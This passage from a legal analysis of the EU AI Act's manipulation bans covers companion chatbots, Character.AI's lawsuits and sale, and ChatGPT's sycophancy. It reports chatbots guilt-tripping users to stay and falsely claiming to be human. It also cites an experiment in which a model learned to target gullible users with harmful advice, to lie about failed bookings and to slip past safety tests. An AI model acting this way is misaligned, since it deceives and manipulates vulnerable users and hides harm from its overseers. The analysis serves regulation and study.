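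For everyone else, loneliness can count under the manipulation ban in three ways. If an app plays on a user's loneliness, that can help show that its technique is manipulative. Loneliness also affects whether the technique distorts the user's behaviour, because a plea to stay may have little effect on someone with dinner plans and a strong one on someone who has spoken to nobody else all day. Finally, it affects how serious the harm is, because a person with few other contacts loses more when an app displaces those contacts.

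Article 5(1)(a) still requires a prohibited technique, even when the user is lonely. An app that finds lonely adults through advertising and then offers them honest, pleasant conversation does not breach it, however much they come to rely on the app. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC criticise the exclusion of lonely and grieving people from the exploitation ban because, they argue, these people are the apps' main targets. In practice, the exclusion leaves authorities with the manipulation ban, under which a breach is harder to prove.

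### A guilt-inducing goodbye, condition by condition

Suppose a company offers a companion app to adults in the EU. When a user says goodnight, the character sometimes replies that it exists only for them and begs them not to go, in the words De Freitas and colleagues used in their experiment. The model generates this reply itself, and nobody at the company wrote it.

The app clearly meets the condition of being an AI system on the EU market. The model infers its reply from the conversation, and the company both provides and runs the system.

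There is a strong case that the chatbot's reply is a banned technique, because it comes just after the user has announced a decision and puts emotional pressure on them to reverse it. The fact that most people see through the reply is not a defence, since the ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist. The reply also resembles a hidden "cancel" button, because both make it harder for users to act on a decision. Such buttons are "dark patterns", interface designs that mislead or coerce users. In paragraph 139 of the Guidelines, the European Commission counts dark patterns as examples of manipulative or deceptive techniques when they are likely to cause significant harm.

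The reply may also be deceptive, because the character claims to have a need and the company has no reason to think it does. Telling users that they are talking to an AI weakens this argument but does not defeat it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot raised people's ratings of how conscious AI seems by 11 points out of 100, although they all knew they were talking to a machine.

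The company could answer that the line was an incidental by-product of training on human dialogue. This might work for a rare reply that the company had tested for and tried to prevent. It is much weaker if such replies follow about one goodbye in twelve, as in the audit, and anyone in the industry could have read about them since 2025. The company could also answer that the user asked for it. Someone who picks a possessive character for a role-play expects possessive lines, and consent can turn a manipulative technique into an open one. Some of the characters in the audit may have been possessive by design, because the researchers chose at random among popular characters on three of the apps. This argument does not help an app whose standard character begs users to stay.

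**Material distortion.** The randomised experiment proves an effect on behaviour, and authorities won't have such proof in most cases. But the effect is small, since people stayed for 42 seconds instead of 16. Someone who said goodbye ten times a day and got this reply every time would lose about four minutes a day. This delay looks like the minor influence that the European Commission excludes.

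A few people may stay much longer than the average. The times varied widely (the standard deviation was 91 seconds), so many participants probably left almost at once while others chatted for minutes. The participants also had no prior relationship with the character. An authority could therefore examine how the reply affects attached users, and might find that some regularly stay up for hours after trying to leave, though no published experiment has tested this.

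It is hard to show that the message alone **impairs users' ability to make an informed decision**. Users know that they want to leave and what leaving involves, and most of those who kept writing in the experiment repeated that they wanted to go. The authority would have to argue that guilt or worry about the character makes attached users substantially less able to act on what they know. The experiment gives that argument little support, because guilt did not explain why people stayed.

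A late night or a moment of guilt is not a significant harm. Harm could build up if the app's plea to keep talking comes every evening and the user sleeps badly for months, since the Guidelines let authorities add up repeated small effects. Harm could also be immediate if the plea keeps a suicidal person talking to the app when they were about to call a friend. Both are conceivable, but the authority must show that one of them is reasonably likely.

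There is good evidence that an app's reply to a user's goodbye can prolong the conversation, but little evidence that longer conversations lead to dependence or illness. The trial by Kirk and colleagues links a relationship-seeking style to signs of dependence, but the researchers varied the whole style and did not test goodbyes. They found no damage to health within a month.

The goodbye message alone therefore probably does not breach the manipulation ban. The technique is close to a textbook case, but the message does not meet the ban's harm requirement and most likely does not meet the distortion requirement either. An authority would do better to examine the whole app, treating the goodbye as one of several features that discourage users from leaving. The company holds most of the evidence that could prove such a case: how long its heaviest users stay after a plea, how many of them try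 to quit and come back, what they write about their sleep and their friends, and whether the company tested a plain goodbye and dropped it because people left sooner.

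## Character.AI and companion chatbots used by children

A case against a companion app for adults can fail if nobody can show that the app impaired its users' ability to decide, or that the harm was serious enough. For users under 18, the exploitation ban doesn't require proof of impaired decision-making, and the Guidelines make it easier to show that the harm was serious enough. Much of the public evidence about children and companion chatbots comes from American legal proceedings over one product, Character.AI.

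### How Character.AI works

Character.AI is a website and app on which people chat with artificial characters, by text or in audio calls. The US company Character Technologies has run it since 2022. Users can make a character by giving it a name, a description and an opening line, and share it with everyone else. A language model generates the character's replies. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the characters include celebrities, figures from children's cartoons, and supposed psychologists, therapists and doctors.

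The chat has no set topic or end, and the user can steer it into friendship, romance or an adventure story. People keep up the role play for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

Character.AI describes itself as an entertainment platform in court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). That label makes no difference under Article 5, which depends on what a system does to people. Users wrote many of the characters, but the company is still responsible for the replies as both provider and deployer, because its model generates them and someone who invents a character for fun is not a deployer.

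### What minors could do before and after late 2025

By 13 March 2025, people had created more than 21.6 million Character.AI accounts in the United States, including more than 2.1 million on which the user had declared an age under 18. Kentucky's attorney general took these figures from the company's records, and a coalition of state attorneys general repeated them in a court notice that Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises. The real number of minors was probably higher, since a child can enter any date of birth. The attorneys general say that minors used the service widely from 2022 through 2025 without adequate age verification, and that the company probably recorded many of them as adults.

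In late 2025 Character.AI removed open-ended chat for users under 18 but still let them use Stories, an interactive fiction feature. The attorneys general object that the restriction does not cover Stories, that it affects only minors whom the company correctly identifies, and that users can get around it. They add that it is voluntary, so a later owner could reverse it.

The EU bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur. For most of that year, Character.AI still offered minors open-ended chat while the exploitation ban was in force.

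### What the lawsuits alleged and how they ended

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, filed a lawsuit in a federal court in Florida against Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired them both. She alleged that her son had become emotionally dependent on a character inspired by *Game of Thrones*, as Dawn reported. According to the attorneys general, she also alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts.

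The company argued that its users have a right under the First Amendment, the free-speech clause of the US constitution, to receive information from generative AI. After a May 2025 order went against it on this point, it asked for permission to appeal immediately, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025).

In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. They did not disclose the terms. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The case settled before trial, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death.

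Public authorities have also sued Character.AI. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company and its founders in January 2026, alleging that the product "exploits the developmental vulnerabilities of children", as quoted in MLex's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit over chatbot safety (US)*. The wording is close to that of Article 5(1)(b), although the claim arises under American law. According to Mondaq's *Kentucky AG Moves to Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats*, Kentucky also alleges that the company failed to introduce effective age verification, parental controls and content filters, and misled parents about the risks. Pennsylvania's medical board sued the company in May 2026 over a character that allegedly posed as a licensed doctor.

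Several other states investigated after Garcia sued and reported possible violations, including minors' exposure to sexual and violent content and to material about self-harm. These reports carry more weight than claims in a private lawsuit because states can demand documents, but they are still not court findings.

The lawsuits are most useful to an authority applying Article 5 as evidence of what the company could foresee. Once Garcia had sued, more than three months before the bans took effect, Character Technologies could not plausibly claim it had never considered that a minor might become dependent on a character.

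### The bankruptcy and the sale

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It blamed high costs, together with possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. Two days later, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court what conditions they wanted any buyer to meet, including better age checks, limits on minors' open-ended chats and safeguards for users in crisis. They had negotiated with the company over such terms before the bankruptcy but had not reached an agreement.

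*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, names the winning bidders. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid more than 32 million dollars for the Character.AI platform, including its brand, apps and AI models, and intends to keep it running. Disney bid 20 million dollars for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete them around the end of the month if the court approves.

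Most of the opposition concerns the stored chats. In November, the Oregon Department of Justice warned that a buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data (*AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*, 2026). Oregon's attorney general had already secured a court-appointed monitor to review the sale of the data, according to the department's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026).

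The company has since said that it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to Smirks and Pangs. It can keep that promise only for the minors it has identified. If the attorneys general are right that it recorded many children as adults, the buyer will receive those children's accounts and conversations too.

A new owner that keeps offering Character.AI in the EU will be responsible for it under the AI Act, at least as a deployer. If it restores open-ended chat for minors, the lawsuits and the states' objections will already be public.

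### Why children may attach more readily

In paragraph 105 of the Guidelines, the European Commission treats children as especially prone to forming attachments to AI systems because they are emotionally and socially immature, and less able to judge what is real and to recognise the intentions behind an interaction with an AI. In an example about games, the Commission adds that children have less self-control, give in to pressure more easily, prefer immediate rewards and find long-term consequences harder to understand.

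Each of these weaknesses matters when a child talks to a companion chatbot. A young child may believe that a character's affection is real. An older child may know that the character is software but never ask why it is so agreeable or how the company benefits from longer conversations. A teenager who understands all of this may still find it hard to stop chatting late at night.

So the relevant vulnerability changes with age, even though the ban protects everyone under 18. An authority acting on behalf of 17-year-olds would have a stronger case if it relied on their susceptibility to pressure rather than on any confusion about what a chatbot is.

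The research behind the claim about attachment is thin. The European Commission cites two works for its example of a human-like chatbot in paragraph 116. *Too human and not human enough* (2022), by Laestadius and colleagues, examines emotional dependence on Replika. *The Future of Child Development in the AI Era* (2024), by Neugnot-Cerioli and Laurenty, collects the views of experts on AI and on child development. Neither is an experiment comparing how children and adults respond to the same chatbot. The large trial by Kirk and colleagues included only adults. Researchers could hardly repeat it with children, because they would have to assign some to a chatbot that might make them dependent.

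The claim that children attach to chatbots more readily than adults do is plausible and fits what is generally known about child development, but nobody has measured the difference. The precautionary approach in paragraph 115 matters because studies to measure this difference may never be possible.

### How the exploitation ban applies

The example in paragraph 116 closely resembles a companion chatbot. The system has a human-like design and simulates emotional responses when it interacts with children. It can exploit their vulnerabilities in a way that fosters unhealthy attachment, manipulates how long they use it and distorts their understanding of real relationships. The European Commission expects this to hinder the development of skills such as empathy and emotional control, and to cause anxiety and dependence on the service.

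The harm in paragraph 116 is less extreme than in the example for adults in paragraph 88. The child's dependence is itself one of the psychological harms, whereas the examples for adults leave open whether dependence alone counts as harm. An authority can therefore argue that a child who cannot give up a character has already suffered harm, without showing that the dependence led to something worse.

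Paragraph 92's lower threshold for harm to vulnerable people also applies, and in paragraph 115 the European Commission says that a risk acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children. Six months of poor sleep and neglected friendships might set a 12-year-old back more than a 30-year-old, because children that age are still learning how to get on with each other.

The threshold of significant harm still excludes many cases, such as a child who enjoys talking to a cartoon character and is disappointed when the app closes. Paragraph 116 also distinguishes "deliberate addictive and exploitative design features" from legitimate efforts to keep users engaged. Neither ban requires intent, so an authority should treat evidence of it as helpful but not essential, even though the word "deliberate" suggests otherwise.

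The condition of material distortion is easier to meet for children. If an app pleads with children to stay when they say goodbye, an authority does not have to show that guilt impaired their ability to decide, which is the weak point of such a case for adults. It still has to show a substantial change in behaviour, such as a child regularly staying up for hours after trying to leave.

Causation remains the hardest condition to prove. JURIST reported that Setzer had already been struggling with his mental health, and a company in such a case will argue that the harm had other causes. A company with so many young users can foresee that some of them will be depressed, but the authority would still have to show that the chatbot made things worse, for instance by discouraging a child from talking to a parent or continuing the role play after the child mentioned suicide.

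The best evidence would be the conversations, which Character Technologies has stored. An authority could compare what children wrote in their first week with what they wrote months later, and see how the characters responded to signs of distress. The sale to Smirks and Pangs does not include the accounts of known minors, so an authority would first have to find out who will hold those records.

### When a service is not aimed at children

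Character Technologies could argue that it built an entertainment service for everyone and that the characters treat children the same as adults. Paragraph 125 of the Guidelines gives this argument some support, because it places exploitation that works on anyone under the manipulation ban rather than the exploitation ban.

But Article 5(1)(b) does not mention a target audience, and it covers systems that distort behaviour in effect as well as by design. Two of the European Commission's own examples also count against the company:

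- In paragraph 112, a chatbot talks to users "some of whom happen to be migrants". It identifies their discontent and uses it to push them towards extremist views, although nobody designed the service for migrants.
- The rule on known discrimination in paragraph 110 covers a provider that leaves a harmful bias against poor people uncorrected, even if the bias was originally accidental.

By analogy, a general service can exploit a user's age if the system detects the user's immaturity and uses it in a harmful way. It can also do so if the provider knows that many children use the service and are likely to suffer significant harm, but changes nothing.

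The first possibility depends on the conversations. A language model adapts to what a user writes, so a girl who mentions her homework and a quarrel with her mother will get replies that suit a schoolgirl. That is not exploitation, but it could become so if the character persuades her that nobody else understands her and she withdraws from her family as a result.

The second possibility depends on what the company knew, and the case against Character Technologies is stronger on this point. More than two million American users had told the company that they were under 18. It offered them characters from children's cartoons, and a mother had sued it over her son's death. These facts make it difficult to call children an unexpected audience in the months of 2025 before the company withdrew open-ended chat. An EU authority would still need the company's figures for European users and have to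 show that the company knew harm was likely, not just that it knew of unproven allegations.

The case for applying the exploitation ban is weaker when a provider has only a few minors among its users and could not reasonably have detected them. If their presence alone were enough, the ban could cover almost any chatbot once a child used it and came to harm. That would be hard to reconcile with the instruction to read Article 5 narrowly.

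The Court of Justice might reject the analogy and hold that the exploitation ban applies only to providers that target children. An authority would then have to rely on the manipulation ban, under which a breach is harder to prove.

### Age checks and notices that the character is an AI

The European Commission expects providers to build in "effective and verifiable" safeguards against reasonably foreseeable harm, as far as these are feasible and proportionate (paragraph 40). An age check must therefore work in practice, and the provider must be able to show that it does.

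Asking for a date of birth does not meet that standard for a product popular with teenagers, because any child can enter a false date and the company knows this. This is why the American attorneys general want age checks that rely on more than a declared birthday. Providers can estimate age from a user's behaviour or face, or ask for an identity document. These methods make mistakes and require adults to hand over more personal data, so the proportionate choice depends on how dangerous the product is for a child who gets past the check.

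No age check will stop every child, and the Guidelines don't require one that does. A provider has a good defence if it measures how many minors get past its checks, responds when a supposed adult mentions being in seventh grade, and makes the adult version reasonably safe too. Its defence is much weaker if it only removes the accounts of children who were honest about their age.

Notices have a different problem, which is that a character can contradict them. In November 2026 the law scholar Andelka Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked chatbots on several companion services whether they were human. One character on Character.AI answered that she was, and an Oscar Wilde character insisted that he was "quite human". On another service, Nastia, one chatbot said it was not quite human, while a second claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". The assistant Pi said it was an AI.

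Phillips reports only a handful of chats, which don't show how often characters make such claims. The claims may also be innocent role play. An adult who opens a chat with Oscar Wilde knows that he died long ago and may want the model to stay in character. A child may be asking because they don't know, and may believe a confident reply from a character they trust over the small notice under the text box. The therapist character that BEUC's testers met on Character.AI gave evasive answers to the same question. That is more dangerous because a user might rely on the character for treatment.

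A notice gives users little protection if the provider lets its own characters contradict it. Pi's answer shows that a chatbot can be honest about this. A provider could let characters stay in role for most of a story but have them tell the truth when a user seems to be asking seriously. Because this is feasible, a company that relies on the notice alone will struggle to show that it has taken appropriate precautions.

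An honest answer about being artificial would not prevent attachment. The adults in the trial by Kirk and colleagues knew they were talking to a machine, and some still came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The exploitation ban does not require deception, so a provider cannot comply just by making sure children know the character is artificial. It has to change what makes them dependent, for example by removing pleas to stay, limiting late-night use and having the character encourage them to spend time with family and friends.

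## ChatGPT and other general assistants used for emotional support

ChatGPT, made by the US company OpenAI, is a general assistant that people use to write emails, fix code or plan a trip. OpenAI doesn't sell it as a friend, and it has none of Replika's coins, levels or paid romance, but some users still confide in it. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the think tank European Policy Centre, Goutbeek (2026) writes that more than 100 million Europeans use ChatGPT. He says many of the people who come to treat an AI system as a therapist, friend or partner weren't looking for one. They began with practical tasks, came to trust the answers, and later turned to it with emotional problems.

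A general assistant has few companion features for an authority to point to. The authority has to ask what the model learned to do in training, and whether the manipulation ban covers behaviour that nobody at the company wanted.

### How training on approval produces flattery

A language model first learns to predict text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then trains the model on examples of good answers, has it write answers of its own and scores them. Each round of training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

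The last of these causes the trouble, because people who click thumbs-up rate an answer by how it strikes them at that moment. Someone who reads that their business plan is brilliant, or that the quarrel was all their sister's fault, is more likely to click than someone who reads an objection. Training strengthens whatever earned the clicks, so no intent to please is needed for the model to develop a habit of telling people what they would like to hear. Researchers call this habit sycophancy.

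Training can also teach a model to treat some users differently from others. A model's answer depends on everything the user has written so far, including signs of how trusting or lonely they are. If trusting users reward flattery and sceptical users punish it, the model gets the highest total score by flattering trusting users and giving sceptical ones straight answers.

### An experiment with simulated users

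*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. They had other language models play the users and give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, then retrained the model on this feedback over several rounds.

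They chose four situations in which they expected problems. Within a few rounds the model had learned harmful behaviour in all of them:

- Users tempted by drugs, violence or theft got encouragement, because they rewarded it.
- When a booking tool failed, the model claimed that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- People wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, no longer heard about the risks.
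- On political questions, the model agreed strongly with the user, however extreme the view.

The researchers then made the first situation more realistic. Only 2% of the simulated users now rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to identify these users and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible.

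Adding standard safety examples to the training data hardly reduced the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data, although the model then did better on safety tests. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped more. But in the booking task, the model trained on filtered data stopped lying about bookings and instead steered people away from making them, which is harder to detect. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and showed none when only 2% of users were affected.

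No real people took part, and the simulated feedback rewarded harm more plainly than most users would. The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but not how common it is in products. It still matters for Article 5, because an authority that tested such an assistant with a few ordinary accounts would probably see only the good advice that 98% of users get. To find the harmful advice, it would need conversations like those the model was trained on, which the company holds.

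### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A milder version of the problem soon appeared in a real product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

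Before the launch, automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no launch test for it. The company decided to go ahead because users had responded well, although it had also trained the model partly on user approval.

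By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI realised that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the model's metrics looked good.

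Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that the earlier GPT-4o, which OpenAI had restored, still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model when the company withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. According to Goutbeek, OpenAI first tried to retire the model in August 2025 but brought it back within days after protests from users who had formed emotional bonds with it. Those bonds gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep the model, but they were also a safety reason to withdraw it.

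### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that studied whether heavy use of ChatGPT harms people. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly gave each person one of three versions: text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned each person one of three tasks, making nine groups in all: a free choice of topic, a daily personal topic (such as what the person was grateful for) or a daily impersonal one.

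Participants spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT on average, and the heaviest user nearly 28. At the end of the month, people who had used it longer each day were more emotionally dependent on it (regression coefficient 0.10, on a scale from 1 to 5). They also reported more problematic use (0.04), more loneliness (0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4) and less contact with other people (−0.05 on a scale from 0 to 5).

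These figures do not prove that long conversations caused the harm. The researchers assigned the version and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk, and people whose lives were getting worse may have talked more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused the slight overall fall in loneliness during the month.

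The differences between the randomly assigned groups were small. Compared with people who used text for the same amount of time each day, people using the neutral voice were slightly less dependent (−0.07), as were people using the engaging voice (−0.11). Some of these advantages faded with heavy use, most clearly for the neutral voice. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier (0.03) but less dependent (−0.06) than people who could choose their topics. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. Because people talked longest with the engaging voice, adjusting for time makes these comparisons harder to interpret than a direct comparison of the groups.

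A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), also examined real conversations on the service. Most sampled users were neutral or task-focused, but a small group of heavy users often showed emotion. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before this project.

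In a case under the manipulation ban, the two studies would be weak evidence of harm but good evidence of what OpenAI could foresee. By March 2025, a month before the update that made ChatGPT more flattering, OpenAI researchers had co-written a paper linking heavy use to dependence.

### OpenAI's measurements of emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be 750,000 of the 500 million weekly users it had in April, and about 150,000 people if the same share held among 100 million European users. OpenAI warns that such rare cases are hard to detect, that its system flags some conversations wrongly and that the estimates may change considerably.

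The same publication reports that an updated version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers than with GPT-4o, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the sensitive topics overall. These tests measure only what the model writes, so they cannot show whether attached users became less dependent.

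Newer models have not improved steadily. In August 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's everyday model with two new ones, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) includes tests in which simulated users pressure the model throughout a long conversation. Each score is the share of the model's messages that broke none of OpenAI's rules. Scores for users under 18 come from a separate set of difficult examples.

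| Test | Previous model (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Other mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance, users under 18 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |

In tests, the share of Sol's messages that broke the rules on emotional reliance rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. OpenAI treats these results as largely comparable, but acknowledges a statistically significant decline in performance on self-harm tests. It still released the models because undesirable answers had not increased in trials on the live service, and said it would investigate why the results differed. The tests are deliberately hard, so failures should be much rarer in ordinary use.

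GPT-6 Astra came a month later and did better than Sol on emotional reliance among under-18s, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In the card, OpenAI also says the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. An authority could hold OpenAI to that standard, since the company chose it and evidently considers it feasible.

### The Raine lawsuit

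In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, filed the first wrongful-death lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Goutbeek's summary of their complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, gave him guidance on methods and encouraged his final plan. By April 2026 at least seven more lawsuits over suicides had followed. OpenAI reports that a court has since coordinated a number of mental health cases about ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California.

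OpenAI's general statements do not confirm the complaint's allegations. However, the company acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems did not always behave as intended in sensitive situations, and it named long conversations as something to improve. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a similar weakness when its researchers posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT wrote one of them a suicide plan after 65 minutes.

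If a case like this arose in the EU and an authority could prove the facts, the harm would clearly be significant. A manipulative technique would be harder to prove, because dangerous information is not in itself manipulation. The authority would have to show something more, such as steady validation that made a suicidal plan seem reasonable. For a 16-year-old, it could use the exploitation ban, which requires no such technique. As with Character.AI, there would then be a dispute over whether a service offered to everyone exploits the young people its provider knows are using it.

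### When learned flattery counts as manipulation

Under paragraphs 69 and 73 of the European Commission's Guidelines, the ban can apply even if nobody intended a chatbot to flatter or deceive users. It can therefore cover flattery that the chatbot learned from users' clicks, and deception such as the false booking confirmations in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

The provider's best defence is the exception for "merely incidental" behaviour, a phrase the Guidelines do not define. The exception fits a stray flattering line learned from training text, but it fits poorly when a reward signal has repeatedly favoured flattery, because the training has then selected for it, whether or not the developers intended that.

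The exception also depends on the provider's precautions. Under paragraph 40, the provider of a general-purpose system used as a chatbot should, before release, design it safely and ethically and include technical safeguards, restrictions on use, user controls and proper instructions. Terms of use alone cannot do all this. In paragraph 41, the European Commission accepts that some providers will have to rely mainly on instructions and restrictions, particularly under bans tied to a very specific purpose, such as recognising emotions at work. OpenAI can test and change how its model talks to people, even though it cannot know every workplace that uses it.

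Other companies also build products on such models. A company that turns a general model into a possessive companion is responsible for that product as its provider. The supplier of the model is expected to forbid prohibited uses and to act if it learns of one, but it does not have to monitor everything its customers do.

**The April update** probably did not breach the ban on its own, although the ban had been in force since February. Validating anger and urging impulsive acts can be a manipulative technique, and the reward signal makes it hard to argue that the behaviour was incidental. But nobody has measured whether the update changed people's decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. An authority would struggle to prove that the update materially distorted behaviour, or that significant harm was reasonably likely in so short a time.

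Since May 2025 OpenAI has known that training on users' clicks can make its model flatter them, that users can be satisfied with a model that is unsafe, and that it should have given more weight to its testers' unease. If it released another sycophantic model without testing for that trait, or kept one running for months, it could hardly call the result unforeseeable.

A company that studies its own product is at little disadvantage, even though each study adds to what it knows, because the test in paragraph 94 is what a provider *could* reasonably have foreseen. A competitor that never looks at its heaviest users therefore gains little from its ignorance. The company can also use its findings to show that it acted on them.

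Suppose two providers each find that some of their heaviest users sleep badly and cannot cut down their use. The first retrains its model to stop encouraging exclusive attachment, and keeps adjusting it until checks show that those users have recovered. The second sees that its affected users renew their subscriptions, and leaves its model unchanged. If the model's behaviour amounts to a manipulative technique, the second provider is much more likely to breach the ban.

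OpenAI's record lies between the two. It has added tests, reminders to take breaks, referrals to helplines and "safety summaries", which carry signs of risk from one conversation to the next. OpenAI writes that these summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, so they would not detect gradually growing dependence. The August 2026 release counts against the company to some extent, because it had measured worse performance on self-harm before launch, though it also had live results that suggested the opposite.

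The legal scholar Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that the Act can deal with this kind of harm at all. A chatbot may worsen someone's state of mind over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. He adds that labelling a chatbot as AI may even deepen users' trust in it. The Guidelines allow authorities to add up small effects, so the main obstacle is proof rather than the wording of the ban. An authority would have to find the pattern, among thousands of messages, that led a person to decisions they would not otherwise have made.

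### Adverts next to a confidant

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would introduce advertising in the free version of ChatGPT. It promised to label adverts clearly and keep them separate from the answers. According to Goutbeek, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI warned that people tell chatbots about their medical fears and relationship problems, and that advertising built on this creates "potential for manipulation". Goutbeek argues that advertising rewards a company for encouraging attachment, which keeps users from switching to a rival, and the sharing of intimate data, which makes adverts more valuable.

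The European Commission says in paragraph 133 of the Guidelines that using AI to tailor adverts to people's preferences is not inherently manipulative, as long as it involves no banned technique or harmful exploitation. Paragraph 82, by contrast, describes a chatbot designed to exploit users' emotional dependency or specific vulnerabilities in adverts to push them into significantly harmful financial decisions. Such a chatbot is likely to fall under the ban if the other conditions are met.

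Some invented adverts show where the line might run:

| Advert | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A user asks about tents and sees a labelled advert for tents below the answer | Ordinary advertising |
| A user who has been writing about a divorce sees a labelled advert for a dating app | Probably outside both bans, though data protection law limits the use of such conversations |
| The system detects when attached users feel most desperate and then shows them a "healing" course costing 6,000 euros | Manipulation ban may apply, if buyers suffer serious financial harm |
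| The assistant recommends an expensive loan as a caring friend would and conceals that the lender has paid for it | Manipulation ban may apply, if borrowers end up in serious debt |

In the first two cases the conversation only supplies the advert's topic, but in the last two the advert works because the user depends on the assistant or trusts it. If OpenAI keeps its promise to separate adverts from answers, that rules out the loan recommendation. A label would not protect users from the badly timed course advert, because a desperate person can recognise an advert and still be unable to resist it. Using the same timing to sell a 10-euro candle would be just as manipulative, but it would not cause significant harm because so little money is at stake.

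An advertising system trained to increase purchases could also learn that people buy more when they are distressed and time its ads accordingly, even if nobody designed it to, just as the model in the simulation learned which users would reward bad advice. The company would therefore have to check whether its system had learned this.

Advertising may also change the assistant itself. The longer people talk, the more adverts they see, so OpenAI has a reason to add engagement to the reward signals used to train the model. The model could then learn to keep lonely people talking, even if every advert were labelled and harmless. An authority could investigate this by asking OpenAI for the reward signals it used before and after January 2026, and for any tests of how those signals affected its heaviest users.

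## Therapy and well-being chatbots

Some companies build chatbots to help people with depression, anxiety or unhealthy habits. Many of these products take the user through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking therapy in which people learn to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. Others mostly let the user talk and offer encouragement. Unlike a companion app, a therapy chatbot has a purpose outside the conversation, such as helping the user feel calmer, sleep better or smoke less. An authority can therefore compare the product's behaviour with that purpose.

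### Medical device or well-being app

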